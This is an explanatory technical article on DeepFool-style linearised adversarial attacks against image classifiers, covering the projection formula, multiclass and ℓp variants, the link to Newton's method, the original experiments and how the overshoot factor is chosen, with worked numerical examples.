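# Linearised adversarial attacks with overshoot, from DeepFool to image deformations

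## What the attack measures, and the linear case

A linearised adversarial attack finds a small change to an input, usually an image, that makes a classifier assign it to a different class. At each step, the attack replaces the classifier with a linear approximation, computes the shortest move to the edge of the current class under that approximation, and makes that move. A small extra push, called the overshoot, then carries the input past the edge. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) introduced the attack of that name to measure how robust image classifiers are, and several later attacks keep its basic step.

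The altered input is called an adversarial example. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) defines this as an input designed to make a model err, although a human would still take it for a valid input. The perturbation is the difference between the original and the altered input. DeepFool is an untargeted attack, so any change of class counts as success, whereas a targeted attack has to produce a particular class.

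### Scores, gradients and the decision boundary

A classifier gives each input x one score, or logit, per class and predicts the class with the highest score. An attack compares the class predicted for the original input with some other class. The margin function f(x) is the other class's score minus the original class's score. It is negative when the original class leads, zero when the two tie, and positive when the other class leads. Papers differ on the sign. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (Pintor, Brendel and colleagues, 2021) subtracts in the opposite order, so a negative value there marks success.

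The gradient ∇f(x) has one entry per input value, giving the rate at which f changes as that value increases. It points in the direction in which f increases fastest, and its length is that rate of increase. A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 input values, so the gradient has 3,072 entries.

*The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2026) defines the boundary between two classes as the set of inputs at which their scores are equal. Only part of that set affects predictions, since a third class may score higher than both. The decision boundary proper is the part where the two classes tie for the highest score.

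Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues define the robustness of a classifier at x as the length of the minimal perturbation, the shortest one that changes the decision. This length is the distance from x to the decision boundary. The measure is appealing because it covers every direction. If the boundary is 2 units away, no perturbation shorter than that can change the decision. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, calls this quantity the "local robust radius".

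For ordinary networks, the boundary is close to the input in many directions. Paiton and colleagues took 100 correctly classified test images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. For each image, they searched for the nearest boundary point, then for the nearest one in a direction at right angles to the first, and so on. The distance grew slowly from one direction to the next. Adversarial training, in which a classifier learns from attacked inputs, moved the boundary farther away and flattened it. A linear approximation works better on a flatter boundary, but it must also hold over the longer distance.

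### What counts as a small change

The length of a perturbation depends on the norm. Three are common:

- The ℓ2 norm is Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.
- The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes.
- The ℓ∞ norm is the largest single change.

A perturbation of (1.2, 1.6) to a two-value input has length 2 in ℓ2, 2.8 in ℓ1 and 1.6 in ℓ∞. These lengths can differ much more when the input has many values. If 10,000 values each change by 0.01, the ℓ∞ length is 0.01, the ℓ2 length is 1 and the ℓ1 length is 100. A reported distance therefore means little without its norm. Zhao describes an ℓ∞ limit as a model of many tiny changes spread over the input and an ℓ2 limit as a cap on overall size, but says neither models human perception perfectly. A perturbation that is short in either norm may still be visible.

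Input values also have a permitted range. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a perturbation that pushes one to 1.1 produces an invalid image. Pintor and colleagues include this restriction in the problem their attack solves, but the definition in *DeepFool* omits it. Two attacks can therefore measure distances to the same boundary while solving slightly different problems.

### Smallest perturbation or fixed limit

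An attack has two conflicting aims, a confident misclassification and a small perturbation. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) sorts gradient-based attacks by how they handle this trade-off. Fixed-budget attacks set a maximum perturbation size ε and search within it for the perturbation that causes the largest error. Minimum-norm attacks, which include DeepFool and its relatives, search for the smallest perturbation that causes any error.

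Running a fixed-budget attack at ε = 0.5 measures how many inputs it can get misclassified within that limit, and a different limit requires another run. A minimum-norm attack returns a distance for each input, and Pintor and colleagues point out that these distances give the accuracy under attack at every limit. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) ranked robust classifiers with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks that works at a fixed limit, and then moved the limit away from its usual value. Under ℓ2, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 classifiers moved at least five places in the ranking. One classifier may hold up better against small perturbations and another against large ones, which a ranking at a single ε cannot show.

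Fixed-budget attacks are still useful when an application sets a definite limit on perturbations. The question is then whether any perturbation within the limit works, and an attack that tries to maximise the error within that limit addresses it directly.

All attacks in the DeepFool family need the classifier's gradients. In practice, this requires white-box access, which Wiyatno and colleagues define as complete access to the model, including its architecture and parameters. The gradients must also be informative. Some defences hide or distort them, which is called gradient masking, and a linearised attack can then miss a nearby boundary.

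### Success rate and perturbation size

Evaluators usually report the attack's success rate and the mean or median perturbation size. The success rate is the share of correctly classified inputs whose classification the attack changes, within any stated size limit. The perturbation size describes how far the inputs had to move.

Suppose an attack finds perturbations of length 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.9 and 3.0 for five correctly classified inputs. Its success rate is 60% at a limit of 0.5, 80% at a limit of 1 and 100% with no limit. The mean length is 1.0, twice the median of 0.5, because of the one perturbation of length 3.0. The median is also the limit at which half the attacks succeed, as Cinà and colleagues note. If the attack fails on some inputs, those inputs have no length, so a mean over the successes alone leaves out what may be the hardest cases and is too low. The median avoids this problem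 if each failure is counted as infinitely long and fewer than half the attacks fail.

The denominator of the success rate also needs checking. Cinà and colleagues divide by the number of inputs in the test set and define robust accuracy as one minus the success rate, so inputs that the classifier already gets wrong count as successes with a perturbation of size zero. If a classifier is right on 90% of inputs before the attack and 40% after it, the success rate is 60% by their definition, but 50 out of 90, or about 56%, if only the correctly classified inputs are counted.

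Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues report the ℓ2 length of the perturbation divided by the ℓ2 length of the image, averaged over the test images. For the image classifier GoogLeNet on ImageNet, this average was 0.0019, or about 0.2%.

The size of a successful perturbation is only an upper bound on the distance to the boundary, because a better attack might find a shorter one. Scionis and colleagues state this for minimum-norm attacks in general. Even a success rate close to 100% is weak evidence that the reported distances are close to minimal. In the *AttackBench* comparison on CIFAR-10, one widely available implementation of DeepFool had an ℓ2 success rate of 98.6% but an optimality score of only 40.6%, while the best ℓ2 attack scored 92.9%. The score compares an attack's perturbations with the smallest that any attack in the benchmark found, and 100% means that the attack matched them on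 every input.

### The projection onto a hyperplane

The minimal perturbation has an exact formula when the margin function is linear, f(x) = wᵀx + b. Here w is a fixed list of weights, b is a constant, and wᵀx is the sum of the input values, each multiplied by its weight. The gradient is w everywhere, and the boundary f = 0 is a hyperplane, which is a line for inputs with two values and a plane for inputs with three.

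Start at x₀, where f(x₀) is negative. A perturbation r reaches the boundary if f(x₀ + r) = 0, which means wᵀr = |f(x₀)|. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, wᵀr can be no larger than ‖w‖‖r‖, where ‖·‖ is the ℓ2 norm. So r must have a length of at least |f(x₀)|/‖w‖. The inequality becomes an equality only when r points along w, and that leaves a single solution:

r = |f(x₀)| w / ‖w‖², with length |f(x₀)| / ‖w‖.

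Geometrically, this is the perpendicular from x₀ to the hyperplane. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues build their attack on this formula, and *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (2026) gives it as a lemma. The formula combines how far the other class's score is behind with how quickly that gap closes in the steepest direction.

The function f = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 10 has w = (3, 4) and ‖w‖ = 5. If the attack starts at the origin, where f = −10, the formula gives r = (10/25) × (3, 4) = (1.2, 1.6), which has length 2. At the new point f = 3.6 + 6.4 − 10 = 0, so the point is exactly on the boundary.

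Other norms have their own shortest moves. Zhao gives the general distance for a linear classifier as |f(x₀)|/‖w‖_q, where perturbations are measured in ℓp and 1/p + 1/q = 1. For ℓ2 this is the formula above. For ℓ∞ the denominator is the ℓ1 norm of w, and every input value changes by the same amount. For ℓ1 the denominator is the largest weight in absolute value, and it is enough to change the input value that carries it. In the example:

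| Norm to minimise | Shortest move | ℓ1 length | ℓ2 length | ℓ∞ length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | (0, 2.5) | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| ℓ2 | (1.2, 1.6) | 2.8 | 2 | 1.6 |
| ℓ∞ | (1.43, 1.43) | 2.86 | 2.02 | 1.43 |

All three moves end on the boundary, and each is the shortest only in its own norm. An attack that minimises ℓ2 length therefore tends to overstate the ℓ∞ distance, and vice versa.

A neural network's margin function is nonlinear, but it is roughly linear near any given input. Replacing w with ∇f(x) in the projection gives the linearised step, which DeepFool repeats from each new point. The same estimate is useful in other kinds of attack. Until their attack finds its first adversarial example, Pintor and colleagues use the score gap divided by the gradient's norm to decide how far it should reach.

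### Several classes

With more than two classes, there is one margin function for each class k other than the original. Its value at the input is f_k, and its gradient w_k is the difference between the gradients of the scores for class k and the original class. If the scores are linear, the region where the original class has the highest score is a polyhedron, and each face is its boundary with one other class. The minimal perturbation reaches the nearest face, so the attack picks the class with the smallest distance |f_k|/‖w_k‖.

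The class with the nearest boundary need not be the runner-up. Suppose one class is behind by 5 points and its margin function has a gradient of norm 1, while another is behind by 6 points with a gradient of norm 3. The first boundary is 5 units away and the second is 2. The second class has the lower score but is easier to reach, because each unit of movement towards its boundary closes three points of the gap. An attack that always targeted the runner-up would give a distance of 5 and overstate the robustness by a factor of 2.5.

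For linear scores, the shortest move to the nearest hyperplane ends on the true decision boundary, because every other hyperplane is farther away and the move cannot cross one first. For a network, the distances are estimates, and the ranking of classes can change as the input moves.

The norm can also change which class is nearest. Suppose two classes are both behind by 6 points, with gradients (3, 0) and (2, 2). The first class is nearer in ℓ2, where the distances are 2 and about 2.12, but the second is nearer in ℓ∞, where they are 2 and 1.5. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues therefore change the norm in both the class comparison and the step when they adapt DeepFool to ℓ∞.

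### The overshoot

The projection ends where two scores tie, so the decision has not yet changed. Rounding error may also leave the point slightly on the original side. The usual remedy is to lengthen the displacement r by a small fraction η, the overshoot, to (1 + η)r. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues observed that their procedure often converged to a point on the boundary, so they multiplied the final perturbation by 1 + η, with η = 0.02. Longari et al. (2025), in *Assessing the Resilience of Automotive Intrusion Detection Systems to Adversarial Manipulation*, give the same reason for the factor, but they apply it within each step and tried several sizes.

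In the worked example, η = 0.02 changes the perturbation to (1.224, 1.632). Its length rises from 2 to 2.04, and f rises from 0 to 0.2. For every linear margin function, the margin after the overshoot is η|f(x₀)|, and the excess, meaning the extra length as a fraction of the shortest perturbation that would have worked, is η. Apart from rounding, any positive η changes the decision, so a larger η only adds unnecessary length.

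On a network, the linearised step can stop short of a curved boundary or land well past it. The overshoot may then make the attack succeed, save it another step, or only lengthen a perturbation that had already crossed. It also increases the measured distance. If a boundary is 2 units away, an evaluator using η = 0.02 measures 2.04, while one using η = 0.1 measures 2.2 on the same classifier. Choosing η therefore means weighing any gain in success or speed against the loss of accuracy in the measured distance.

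## Running DeepFool step by step

On a network, DeepFool repeats the projection, making a new linear approximation at each point it reaches. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues describe the procedure for two classes, then extend it to any number.

### The loop for two classes

With two classes there is a single margin function f. The attack sets x₀ to the original input and repeats four steps, starting with i = 0:

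1. Check the decision at xᵢ. If it differs from the decision at x₀, leave the loop.
2. Compute the margin f(xᵢ) and the gradient ∇f(xᵢ). Together they give the linear approximation f(xᵢ) + ∇f(xᵢ)ᵀr, where r is a displacement from xᵢ.
3. Find the shortest r for which this approximation is zero, which is rᵢ = |f(xᵢ)| ∇f(xᵢ) / ‖∇f(xᵢ)‖².
4. Move to xᵢ₊₁ = xᵢ + rᵢ and go back to step 1.

After the loop, the attack adds up all the steps and multiplies the total by 1 + η, with η = 0.02. The perturbation size is the length of this total. If the steps point in different directions, the total is shorter than the combined length of the steps.

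Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues point out that DeepFool is also a form of gradient descent whose step size adapts automatically, so the user doesn't have to choose one. The attack multiplies the gradient by |f(xᵢ)|/‖∇f(xᵢ)‖², which it recomputes at each point.

The published loop can run forever, because if every step stops slightly short of the boundary, the check in step 1 never succeeds and the attack never reaches the overshoot. *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (Papernot, Faghri and colleagues, 2016) describes a software version that also stops after a maximum number of iterations or when the updates become vanishingly small. Another solution is to check the decision after multiplying the total displacement so far by (1 + η), instead of at xᵢ. Implementations differ in such details, so two programs called DeepFool can return different distances.

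A flat region causes a different problem. If the gradient is zero, the formula in step 3 is undefined, and if the gradient is tiny, the step can be enormous.

### A worked example

Let f(x) = x₁² + 4x₂² − 4. The boundary f = 0 is an ellipse that extends 2 units from its centre along the first axis and 1 unit along the second. The original class is inside the ellipse, where f is negative, and the attack starts at (1, 0.5).

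At this point f = 1 + 1 − 4 = −2. The gradient is (2x₁, 8x₂) = (2, 4), and its squared norm is 20. The linearised step is (2/20) × (2, 4) = (0.2, 0.4), with length 0.447. It leads to (1.2, 0.9), where the linear approximation is zero but f itself is 1.44 + 3.24 − 4 = 0.68. The decision has changed, so the loop ends after one step.

The step was longer than necessary because f curves upwards. After a fraction t of the step, f = −2 + 2t + 0.68t², and the linear approximation leaves out the last term. The true f reaches zero at t ≈ 0.789, so a displacement of length 0.353 in the same direction would have been enough. The overshoot lengthens the perturbation slightly more, to (0.204, 0.408), or 0.456 units, although the input had already crossed the boundary.

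The nearest boundary point is about (1.111, 0.832), at a distance of 0.350. DeepFool's perturbation is 28% longer than this minimum before the overshoot and 30% longer after it. Almost all of the excess comes from moving too far in a good direction. A line search would reduce it to about 1% by shortening the perturbation along its own direction until it only just crosses the boundary.

The remaining 1% is due to the direction. The shortest path to a smooth boundary meets it at a right angle, so it follows the gradient at the boundary point it reaches. That gradient is about (2.22, 6.65) here, but DeepFool can only use the gradient at the starting point, which is (2, 4). The two directions differ by about 8 degrees, which makes little difference here but could matter more on a boundary that bends more sharply.

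If the original class were outside the ellipse, the linearised steps would approach the boundary but never cross it, so the attack would need the overshoot.

### The loop for several classes

In Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' multiclass version, each iteration recomputes the estimated distance |f_k|/‖w_k‖ from the current point to the boundary with every other class k, then takes the linearised step towards the nearest boundary.

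The linear approximations replace the region of the original class with a polyhedron, and each iteration builds a new polyhedron around the current point. The original class stays fixed, but the class that the attack moves towards can change between iterations. A step towards one class may also land in another, which still ends the loop because it only checks whether the input has left its original class.

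The comparison takes a lot of computation when there are many classes, because each iteration needs the gradient of every score. That means ten gradients for CIFAR-10 and a thousand for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. CleverHans, the library that Papernot and colleagues describe, compares only a chosen number of top-scoring classes. This saves time, but the attack may overestimate the distance to the nearest boundary if that boundary belongs to a class it leaves out.

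The scores should be logits. *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (Mickisch, Assion and colleagues, 2020) describes the same loop with class probabilities, which are the softmax of the logits. Both kinds of score give the same decision boundary but different linearised steps.

If two classes have linear logits that differ by 5, and the gradient of that difference has norm 1, the boundary is 5 units away and a step based on the logits lands exactly on it. The probabilities are about 0.9933 and 0.0067. Their difference is 0.9866, but it changes at a rate of only 0.0133 per unit of movement, because softmax is nearly flat when one probability is close to 1. A step based on the probabilities would therefore be about 74 units long. It would cross the boundary and end the loop, and the attack would return a distance almost 15 times too large.

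### Other norms

For a general ℓp norm, let q = p/(p − 1). The attack picks the class with the smallest |f_k|/‖w_k‖_q and then moves by

rᵢ = (|f_k| / ‖w_k‖_q^q) · |w_k|^(q−1) ⊙ sign(w_k).

The absolute value, power and sign apply to each entry of w_k, and ⊙ multiplies vectors entry by entry. Under the linear approximation, the step closes the gap exactly, since w_kᵀrᵢ = |f_k|. By Hölder's inequality, which generalises the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, no shorter step in the ℓp norm can do so.

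For p = 2, q is also 2, and the formula reduces to the step used so far. For p = ∞, q is 1 and the power q − 1 is 0, so the step becomes

rᵢ = (|f_k| / ‖w_k‖₁) · sign(w_k).

The formula is undefined at p = 1, so an ℓ1 version needs a separate rule that changes only the input value with the largest weight.

For the ellipse, the first step in each norm is:

| Norm | Linearised step | Point reached | f at that point | Length of step | Length of minimal perturbation |
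|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | (0, 0.5) | (1, 1) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.366 |
| ℓ2 | (0.2, 0.4) | (1.2, 0.9) | 0.68 | 0.447 | 0.350 |
| ℓ∞ | (0.333, 0.333) | (1.333, 0.833) | 0.56 | 0.333 | 0.272 |

All three steps cross the boundary on the first attempt. Before the overshoot, their excess is 37% in ℓ1, 28% in ℓ2 and 23% in ℓ∞. The ℓ1 and ℓ∞ steps happen to point in exactly the right direction here, so a line search would make both minimal.

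### The link to Newton's method

Newton's method finds a zero of a function of one variable. It replaces the curve with its tangent line, moves to the point where the tangent is zero, and repeats. DeepFool does the same with the equation f(x) = 0, except that x has thousands of entries. A system with more unknowns than equations is called underdetermined and usually has many solutions. Here, the solutions form the classifier's boundary.

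The linear approximation also has many solutions, which form a hyperplane. *A Newton-type Method for Non-smooth Under-determined Systems of Equations* (2025) describes the general procedure as solving the linear approximation, picking one of the solutions, and repeating. DeepFool picks the solution closest to the current point. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues identify their two-class version as an existing form of Newton's method called the normal flow method. The name refers to the direction of the steps. *Least-Change Secant Update Methods for Underdetermined Systems* (Walker and Watson, 1990) explains that each step is at a right angle to the set of points where the function has its current value.

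The versions of DeepFool for other norms have counterparts in the same literature. Polyak and Tremba (2017), in *Solving underdetermined nonlinear equations by Newton-like method*, define the step as the shortest solution of the linearised equation in a chosen norm. With a single equation, this is the ℓp version of DeepFool. Levin and Ben-Israel (2001), in *Directional Newton methods in n variables*, prove fast convergence for a single equation when the step direction is close to the gradient, as in the ℓ2 step, or along the gradient's largest component, as in the ℓ1 step.

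Unlike a root finder, DeepFool stops as soon as the classifier's decision changes, because an attack needs a misclassified input, not an exact tie. *Simple Varieties for Empirical Points* (Fassino and Torrente, 2010) describes the normal flow algorithm, a root finder that runs until its latest step is shorter than a small threshold. If it crosses the zero set before then, it steps back towards it from the other side.

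On the ellipse, a root finder would continue from (1.2, 0.9) to (1.172, 0.815) and then to (1.170, 0.811). The value of f falls from 0.68 to 0.030 and then to 0.00007. These two extra steps shorten the total displacement from 0.447 to 0.355. The limit of the iteration is still about 1.4% farther from the start than the nearest boundary point, so even a fully converged Newton iteration does not return the minimal perturbation. Polyak and Tremba say that an underdetermined equation usually has many solutions, and that they cannot guarantee their method finds the one closest to the starting point.

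### What the convergence theory guarantees

Walker and Watson prove that the normal flow iteration converges to a zero if the gradient changes gradually, its norm stays above some positive value, and |f| is small enough at the start. If the gradient changes at most in proportion to the distance moved, convergence is quadratic, meaning the error after each step is at most a constant times the square of the previous error. This explains why f fell so quickly in the example and makes it plausible that a few steps are enough on a network.

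Polyak and Tremba also give a condition that needs the size of the gradient only at the starting point x₀. Suppose the gradient changes by at most L per unit of distance in a large enough region around x₀. If |f(x₀)| is smaller than ‖∇f(x₀)‖²/(4L), then f has a zero within a distance of 2|f(x₀)|/‖∇f(x₀)‖. For a classifier, the distance to the boundary is then at most twice the length of the first linearised step.

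The condition is stricter than necessary. On the ellipse, L is 8 and the squared gradient norm at the start is 20, so |f| would have to be below 0.625. DeepFool still crosses the boundary in one step, even though |f| is 2. The condition is also hard to apply to a network. Many networks use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and the input itself otherwise. Their gradients jump where a unit switches on or off, and no finite L covers such a jump. The 2025 paper on non-smooth systems handles such functions by replacing the ordinary derivative with a more general one.

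When pure Newton steps are too long, Polyak and Tremba damp them, multiplying them by a factor between 0 and 1. Damping widens the range of starting points from which their method provably converges. DeepFool's overshoot instead lengthens the displacement slightly.

### Why the perturbation need not be minimal

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues describe the multi-class algorithm as greedy and say that it is not guaranteed to find the minimal perturbation. Each step is the shortest move from the current point to the approximate boundary, but the steps combined may not be the shortest move from the original input. After a poor first step, the attack continues from the new point without revising earlier steps.

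The choice of class is greedy as well. Suppose the first approximation underestimates the distance to one boundary, and the attack moves towards it. This may bring the input close enough to that boundary that later iterations keep choosing it, even if another was closer to the original input. The final perturbation can then be too long even if a line search shortens it as much as possible along its direction.

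*Revisiting DeepFool* (2023) proves that the iterations reach the boundary under certain conditions, but notes that the resulting perturbation need not be perpendicular to the boundary. A minimal perturbation must be perpendicular when the boundary is smooth, so reaching the boundary does not guarantee that the perturbation is minimal.

The evidence for DeepFool's accuracy was therefore empirical. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues observed that its perturbations were very small and believed they were good approximations of the minimum. They could compare them with perturbations from other attacks but not with the true minimum, which nobody knew for these networks.

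Mickisch and colleagues used DeepFool to estimate how far images lie from the decision boundary. They say that exact distances are generally intractable, so an estimate has to rely on a reasonable upper bound. While training a network on FASHION-MNIST, a set of small images of clothing, they tracked the average distance for 1,000 randomly chosen images from the training and test sets. The distance jumped after the first pass through the training data and then declined, even while the test error was still falling. If DeepFool failed on an image, they added Gaussian noise and retried until it succeeded. This gives every image a distance, but the distances from retries may be less accurate because the retries start from a different point.

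A trend like this one can be correct even if every distance is too large. If DeepFool overstated all distances by 20%, the relative decline would be the same. The comparison would be misleading if that percentage changed during training, for instance because the boundary became more curved.

### The original experiments

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested DeepFool on six networks: two for MNIST handwritten digits, two for CIFAR-10, and two pre-trained ImageNet classifiers. They measured the average ℓ2 size of the perturbations relative to the images, using the validation images for ImageNet, and recorded the time per image.

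The DeepFool paper compares its method with two earlier attacks. The fast gradient sign method takes a single step, adding ε · sign(∇J) to the image, where J is the training loss and ε is a size that the user chooses. The other attack, by Szegedy and colleagues, searches for the smallest perturbation with L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimiser. Papernot and colleagues formulate this problem as minimising the squared ℓ2 distance to the original, subject to the classifier assigning a chosen class and all pixel values staying between 0 and 1.

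The relative perturbation sizes and times per image were:

| Network | DeepFool | Fast gradient sign | Szegedy and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet (MNIST) | 0.20, 110 ms | 1.0, 20 ms | 0.25, over 4 s |
| Fully connected (MNIST) | 0.11, 50 ms | 0.39, 10 ms | 0.12, over 2 s |
| Network in Network (CIFAR-10) | 0.023, 1,100 ms | 0.12, 180 ms | 0.024, over 50 s |
| LeNet (CIFAR-10) | 0.030, 220 ms | 0.13, 50 ms | 0.039, over 7 s |
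| CaffeNet (ImageNet) | 0.0027, 510 ms | 0.035, 50 ms | not reported |
| GoogLeNet (ImageNet) | 0.0019, 800 ms | 0.047, 80 ms | not reported |

DeepFool found the smallest perturbations on every network. The fast gradient sign method produced perturbations about 3.5 to 5 times as large on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and about 13 and 25 times as large on the two ImageNet networks. The method of Szegedy and colleagues produced perturbations only 4% to 30% larger than DeepFool's.

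DeepFool took about 4 to 10 times as long as the fast gradient sign method, but the method of Szegedy and colleagues took at least 30 times as long as DeepFool. The DeepFool authors ran the MNIST and CIFAR-10 tests on a 2015 laptop without GPU acceleration and the ImageNet tests on a GPU, so times can be compared within a row but not between all rows. They report that DeepFool usually needed fewer than three iterations.

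#### How the fast gradient baseline was set

The comparison with the fast gradient sign method depends on ε, which the authors set to the smallest value at which 90% of the images were misclassified. They did not require 100% because the fast gradient sign method could not reach it on some datasets, even with a very large ε.

This rule gives every image the same perturbation size, which has to be large enough for fairly difficult images. DeepFool sets the size for each image separately. Suppose ten images need sizes of 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 0.10 along their fast gradient sign directions. The 90% rule sets ε to 0.09 for all ten. If each image got only the size it needs, the average would be 0.055. The rule makes the average about 1.6 times as large, even though the directions are the same.

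Other features of the rule favour the baseline. The hardest 10% of images may stay correctly classified, so the average excludes the larger perturbations they would need. The 90% also appears to include images the network misclassified before the attack. CaffeNet had a test error of 42.6%, so if those images stayed misclassified, the attack only had to change about 83% of the correct decisions to reach 90%.

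The factors of 3.5 to 25 therefore reflect both the quality of the direction and how the authors set the perturbation size. A line search on each image along the fast gradient direction would have separated the two. The comparison with Szegedy and colleagues' L-BFGS attack is more informative because that attack also looks for a small perturbation for each image. DeepFool's advantage over it was mainly speed. Some of the remaining difference in size may come from the problem each method solves rather than how it searches. As Papernot and colleagues describe it, the L-BFGS attack has to reach a fixed class and stay within the pixel range, while DeepFool can move to any class and has no range limit.

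#### The ℓ∞ results

The authors repeated the comparison with the fast gradient sign method on the four smaller networks, using the ℓ∞ version of DeepFool. Here the relative size is the largest change to any pixel divided by the image's largest pixel value:

| Network | DeepFool | Fast gradient sign |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet (MNIST) | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| Fully connected (MNIST) | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Network in Network (CIFAR-10) | 0.008 | 0.024 |
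| LeNet (CIFAR-10) | 0.015 | 0.028 |

In ℓ∞, DeepFool's perturbations were again smaller, but the fast gradient sign method's were only about 1.9 to 3 times as large, compared with about 3.5 to 5 times in ℓ2 on the same four networks. A narrower gap is expected because the fast gradient sign method changes every pixel by the same amount, which is efficient in ℓ∞ but makes the perturbation longer than necessary in ℓ2.

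For a two-class network trained with cross-entropy loss, the gradient of the loss points in the same direction as the gradient of the margin. A fast gradient step and the first ℓ∞ DeepFool step therefore change every pixel in the same direction and differ only in size. DeepFool calculates the size from the margin, while the fast gradient method uses a preset ε. For such a network, the choice of ε would explain much of the measured gap, although DeepFool can also correct its direction if it needs a second step.

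#### What an inaccurate measurement can hide

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also tested whether the choice of attack could change a conclusion about robustness. They continued training the CIFAR-10 Network in Network classifier on fast gradient examples, at a tenth of the previous learning rate, and measured its robustness with both DeepFool and the fast gradient method after different numbers of extra passes through the data. When measured with DeepFool, the network became less robust after the first extra pass. The fast gradient measurement did not show this loss and exaggerated the effect of the training. The experiment shows that two attacks can lead to different conclusions about whether a change in training has helped, though it does not establish the network's true robustness.

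## Choosing the overshoot factor

How large η needs to be depends on how the margin function bends between the current point and the boundary.

### When the step stops short

A function is convex along a line if its graph never goes below any of its tangents, and concave if its graph never goes above them. The linearised step ends where the tangent at the current point reaches zero. If f is convex along the step, f is zero or positive there, so the step lands on the boundary or past it. If f is concave, f is zero or negative there, so the step lands on the boundary or short of it.

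The convex function f(t) = −1 + t + 0.2t² has its boundary at t = 0.854, but the linearised step from t = 0 goes to t = 1, which is 17% too far. An overshoot of η = 0.02 raises this excess to 19%, and η = 0.4 raises it to 64%.

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, point out that ReLU networks are piecewise affine, so a linear approximation is exact near the current point. If the whole step stays within one linear piece, it ends exactly where two classes have equal scores. The prediction then depends on rounding and on how the program breaks ties. A small positive η avoids this by moving the point past the tie.

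A step that crosses into another linear piece can miss the boundary, just as it can when f is curved. Suppose f is −1 at t = 0 and rises with slope 1 until t = 0.8, then with slope 0.5, so that the boundary is at t = 1.2. The first step reaches t = 1, where f is still −0.1. The second step uses the new slope and lands on the boundary. An overshoot of 0.02 then multiplies the total displacement by 1.02, which moves the input to t = 1.224.

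### A concave example

Changing one sign in the convex example gives f(t) = −1 + t − 0.2t², which is concave. It crosses zero at t = 1.382. Starting from t = 0, the linearised steps approach this point without reaching it:

| Steps taken | t | f(t) | Slope at t | η needed to cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −0.2 | 0.6 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 1.333 | −0.022 | 0.467 | 0.036 |
| 3 | 1.381 | −0.00045 | 0.448 | 0.0007 |

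The last column is 1.382/t − 1, the fraction by which the attack would have to lengthen the displacement so far. This fraction falls quickly because the steps converge quadratically. A fourth step would reduce it to about 0.0000003.

Suppose the attack tests the point (1 + η)t after each step and stops once the decision has changed. With η = 0.4 it stops after one step, at 1.40, which is 1.3% beyond the decision boundary. With η = 0.1 it stops after two steps, at 1.467 (6.1% beyond), and with η = 0.02 it stops after three, at 1.409 (1.9% beyond). The largest of the three factors therefore gives the shortest perturbation.

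That result is partly luck, because with η = 0.38 the first test, at 1.38, falls just short of the boundary. The attack then takes another step and stops at 1.84, which is 33% too far. For any fixed number of steps, a larger η gives a longer perturbation. But lowering η past one of the thresholds in the table adds a step, and the excess jumps to nearly η.

The excess relative to the length needed can't exceed η if the displacement has not crossed the boundary before the overshoot. The crossing then lies between r and (1 + η)r, so the lengthened displacement is at most 1 + η times the length needed. A small η therefore guarantees a small excess along the chosen direction, but with a large η the excess may be small or large.

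This bound doesn't cover displacements that cross the boundary without overshoot, and those appear to be common. In *SuperDeepFool*, the later version of *Revisiting DeepFool*, Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2023) shrank DeepFool's perturbations for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images on a ResNet18 network and checked how many still fooled it. The success rate fell sharply at about 0.9 of the original length. If an overshoot of 0.02 were the only excess, the drop would come at 1/1.02, or about 0.98. If they used the usual overshoot, many perturbations must have crossed the boundary before it was applied, and reducing η would shorten these only slightly.

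A very large η can make the attack fail. In the example, f becomes negative again beyond t = 3.618, so the input returns to its original class. With η = 3, the tested points are 4, 5.33 and 5.52, all beyond the far boundary. Further steps don't help, because the tested points settle at 5.53.

### The crossing condition

The same reasoning works with many input values. After n steps the attack is at xₙ, and its total displacement is r = xₙ − x₀. Multiplying r by 1 + η moves the input a further ηr. According to the linear approximation at xₙ, the margin is then f(xₙ) + η∇f(xₙ)·r. Since f(xₙ) is negative, the attack crosses the boundary under this approximation if

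η > |f(xₙ)| / (∇f(xₙ)·r),

provided that the denominator is positive.

For the three steps in the table, the formula gives 0.333, 0.0357 and 0.00073. The first value is too low, because f bends below its tangent on the way to the boundary. The condition is necessary but not sufficient when f is concave along the extension, and sufficient but not necessary when f is convex.

The right-hand side also has a geometric meaning. The next linearised step would have length s = |f(xₙ)|/‖∇f(xₙ)‖. If θ is the angle between r and the gradient, the condition becomes

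η > s / (‖r‖ cos θ).

When the next step would point in the same direction as the displacement so far, r, an overshoot η of 0.02 is enough to cross the decision boundary if that step would be shorter than 2% of the length of r. If the angle θ between them is 60 degrees, cos θ is 0.5, so the step would have to be shorter than 1%. At 90 degrees or more, the linear approximation predicts no crossing for any positive η, because lengthening r no longer increases f.

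The condition explains why a small overshoot usually works after enough steps. Suppose the steps converge to a boundary point where the gradient is not zero and makes an acute angle with the total displacement r. As n grows, |f(xₙ)| tends to zero but ∇f(xₙ)·r does not, so the required η tends to zero. Any fixed positive η is therefore eventually large enough, provided it is not so large that the extended displacement leaves the new class again.

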